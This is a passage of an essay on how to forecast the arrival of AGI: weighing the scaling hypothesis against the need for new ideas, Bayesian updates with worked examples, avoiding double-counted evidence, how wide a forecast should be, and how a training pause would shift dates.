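The medians are calculated as if the probability rises in a straight line between the dates shown. With equal weights, the combined median is 2034, two years earlier than the average of the two separate medians, because so much of the probability under the scaling hypothesis falls within a few years.

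The first row rises steeply and then flattens because rapid scaling can't last. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, calls 2028 to 2032 a potentially make-or-break period. Until then, the industry can grow by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses. At current rates, it will be using a huge share of them by 2032, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. Irpan writes that the scaling hypothesis relies heavily on models generating useful training data, since developers have already used most of the public web.

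The line between the hypotheses is blurred. Wiblin notes that companies have found something new to scale each time returns fell. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether the next such change would count as scaling. One workable rule is to count better recipes for pretraining and RL as scaling, and to count a change as a new idea if it alters how a model learns, for instance by letting it retain what it learns during use.

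### Using each piece of evidence once

Time horizons and the cost of RL compute help set the dates in the first row. The horizon trend already includes past gains from RL, so a forecaster who expects those gains to shrink should flatten the trend, but not also lower the weight on scaling for the same reason. Estimates of when researchers will supply the missing abilities belong in the second row. Evidence about learning speed and transfer mainly affects the weights, because it helps show whether current methods can extend to work that no program can check.

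Expert forecasts are best used as a final check, since the experts have seen the same evidence and often defer to one another. Suppose Ana's own analysis gives 2030 and Ben's gives 2040, but Ben respects Ana and announces 2035. Their own analyses average to 2035, but the announced dates average to 2032 or 2033 because Ana's view counts more than once. A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) calls this a "deference cascade" and guards against it, as more forecasters should, by publishing probabilities close to what they believed before deferring to anyone.

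### Updating the weights

New evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if scaling is enough ÷ its chance if new ideas are needed)

If a forecaster gives the scaling hypothesis and its alternative equal weight, an observation twice as likely under the scaling hypothesis changes the weights to 67/33 and moves the median from 2034 to 2032 or 2033. If the forecaster counts the same observation again when a newspaper reports it, and a third time when a well-known expert cites it, the weights become 89/11 and the median moves to about 2031.

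Wiblin says he would update a lot if AI-run shops like those of Andon Labs competed successfully with human managers. Suppose the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 is 60% if scaling is enough and 20% if it isn't. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that scaling is enough would move to 75% after a success. A failure, which is twice as likely if scaling isn't enough, would move her to 33%. If she would move her date earlier after a success, she has to be willing to move it later after a failure.

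The factors in the next table are rough judgements. Each row starts from equal weights and ignores the passing of time.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Favours | Factor | New weights | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controlled test finds that RL on checkable tasks makes models much better at running a business | Scaling | 4 | 80/20 | 2031 |
| AI-run shops do as well as similar shops with human managers | Scaling | 3 | 75/25 | 2032 |
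| Time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling every four months | Scaling | 1.2 | 55/45 | 2034 |
| A model several times larger than any before it brings no jump in ability | New ideas | 2 | 33/67 | 2037 |
| Each new field of work needs as many RL environments as the last | New ideas | 3 | 25/75 | 2038 |

Longer horizons get a small factor because both hypotheses predict further progress where a program can check the work. The result in the fourth row would test Wiblin's explanation of Claude Mythos, which gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. He attributes the jump to the model's size, rumoured to be perhaps five times its predecessor's, and expects a similar jump from each new largest model. The first two rows overlap because both concern transfer to messy work, so a forecaster who saw both results shouldn't multiply their factors.

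Some discoveries should change the forecast dates rather than the weights on the hypotheses. If a laboratory invented a new way for models to learn on the job, and it proved essential, the second hypothesis would be right and AGI would also be closer.

Each year without AGI is also evidence that should lower the weight on scaling. With equal starting weights, that weight falls to 34% if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, and the median moves to about 2039. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2035, the weight falls to 17%. Ord draws a similar conclusion in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin. He argues that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs.

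### How wide the forecast should be

In *Broad timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that almost none of them understands the question better than she does. Experts' own forecasts are also wide when they write them out in full. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

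Ord's own median forecast for "transformative" AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He counts AI as transformative if it could take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the pace of science and technology.

Some of the disagreement Ord relies on is about definitions, and combining forecasts of different events makes the combined forecast too wide. His own target has this problem because he gives several rough markers for it, including AI that could take over and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Broad timelines* objects that these could happen years apart and need separate, though related, forecasts. In reply to a similar objection, Ord said that exact targets can distract. For instance, whether AI can replace 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people. This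 is a fair reason to use a vague target for planning, but nobody can score a forecast of a vague target.

The arguments for committing to a sharp date are mostly about planning, and one can follow them while still believing in a wide distribution. A commenter in *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* thinks planning for a whole distribution is too demanding for individuals, so they should pick a year by which to finish their part of the work, while large funders should use the full range. The commenter who warned of deference cascades accepts broad forecasts but thinks most people should work as if AGI were near, because such work has more leverage and usually stays useful if AGI comes late.

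A narrower distribution may also be more useful. A reply to *Enough about AI timelines*, a post by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that narrower error bars would be very useful for decisions. A forecaster can also learn little from her mistakes if her forecast fits almost any outcome. But she should narrow the range only when she can name the evidence that rules out the years she removes.

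Treating the median as a deadline can lead to bad decisions, however wide the forecast is. Suppose a project pays off in 2037 and is worthless if AGI comes first. With equal weights, it keeps about 40% of its expected value, but someone who treated the 2034 median as a deadline would abandon it. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

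### What a pause would change

A deliberate slowdown of training would delay AGI beyond the date when an unrestricted developer could build it. Forecasters often treat the date when AGI could be built as the date when it will be, which is one of 14 mistakes that Ord lists. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis all wanted the world to develop the capacity for a coordinated pause, so the probability of such a pause is not negligible.

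Suppose governments halt large training runs for two years from 2028. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep studying small models, so half of the usual progress continues. With equal weights, the median for feasibility moves from 2034 to 2035. The chance that AGI has actually arrived stays at 8% for the two years, then rises quickly to about 18% once developers can use the chips and ideas they have accumulated. After that, this chance also runs a year behind the original forecast.

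A forecaster who gave this halt a 30% chance would move her median arrival date only about four months later. A 20% chance of a ban lasting from 2028 until after 2045 would move the median from 2034 to 2037 and cut the chance of AGI by 2045 from 77.5% to 64%.

Ord prefers a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it, to a pause, which implies that development will resume automatically. He thinks a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulated and many developers gathered just below the limit, ready to race. AGI would then become feasible almost as early as without the ban, and could follow soon after the ban ended. But a long moratorium might also come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, leaving less money for chips and research, which would delay feasibility too.

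A halt in training also makes a missed date weaker evidence against scaling. If training stopped in 2028 and there was no AGI by 2030, the weight on scaling should fall from 50% to 46%, not to 34%, because scaling could not have produced AGI in those two years.

### False precision, thin tails and mood

Small differences between medians often mean nothing. A commenter in *What would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* has no good reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50, but can confidently choose 2030 over 2060. The decimals in this example are only there so that readers can check the arithmetic. If any weight on scaling from 30 to 70% seems defensible, the median can only be narrowed to somewhere from 2032 to 2037.

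Forecasting a single year also misleads the public. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027*, but it had moved to 2028 before they published. Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Many news outlets still reported the scenario as a precise prediction, and Ord expects people to dismiss its authors if 2027 passes uneventfully. One reader of his essay suggests giving three numbers, as American colleges do for applicants' test scores. In that format, the equal-weights forecast is a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2044.

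Those three dates are unevenly spaced, and forecasters who ignore this give too little probability to late dates. The mixture gives a 22.5% chance of AGI after 2045, most of it from the possibility that researchers need new ideas and are slow to find them. A symmetrical bell curve with the same 25% and 50% dates would give only about 5%.

Opinion in 2025 and 2026 swung more than the measured trends did. At the start of 2025, after o1 and o3 had raised hopes, the Metaculus forecast for the harder of its two AGI questions was July 2031. By late January 2026 it had moved to November 2033, and by late October it had moved to an earlier date, November 2030. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at roughly the same fast pace since September 2024, and GPT-5 was on that trend even though many people called it a flop when it came out.

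Some of the pessimism of 2025 had good grounds. Wiblin recalls people hoping that RL on maths and code would carry over to messier tasks, but reasoning models still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told him this had lengthened his own timelines. The AI Futures Project also added one to two years to its forecast to account for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out. Other grounds were weaker. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that longer reasoning was making AI uneconomic, but by July he had largely withdrawn this argument. Redwood Research had found that, on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful AI attempt stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer.

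The two-hypothesis model gives a rough estimate of how much evidence such swings need. Moving the median from 2032 to 2034 takes evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if new ideas are needed as it is if scaling is enough. Moving it from 2034 back to 2031 takes evidence that favors scaling by about five to one. A forecaster who makes either change but can't name evidence that strong is probably reacting to the general mood.

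Wiblin's review of early 2026 is a better example. He listed what had surprised him and concluded that his timelines had shortened by about a year. He gave no weight to the impressive four-month doubling of time horizons because he had expected it. But three of his five reasons for an earlier date were useful agents, soaring revenue and faster research at Anthropic, all largely due to the same improvement in coding agents. Updating on each separately would shorten a forecast too much.
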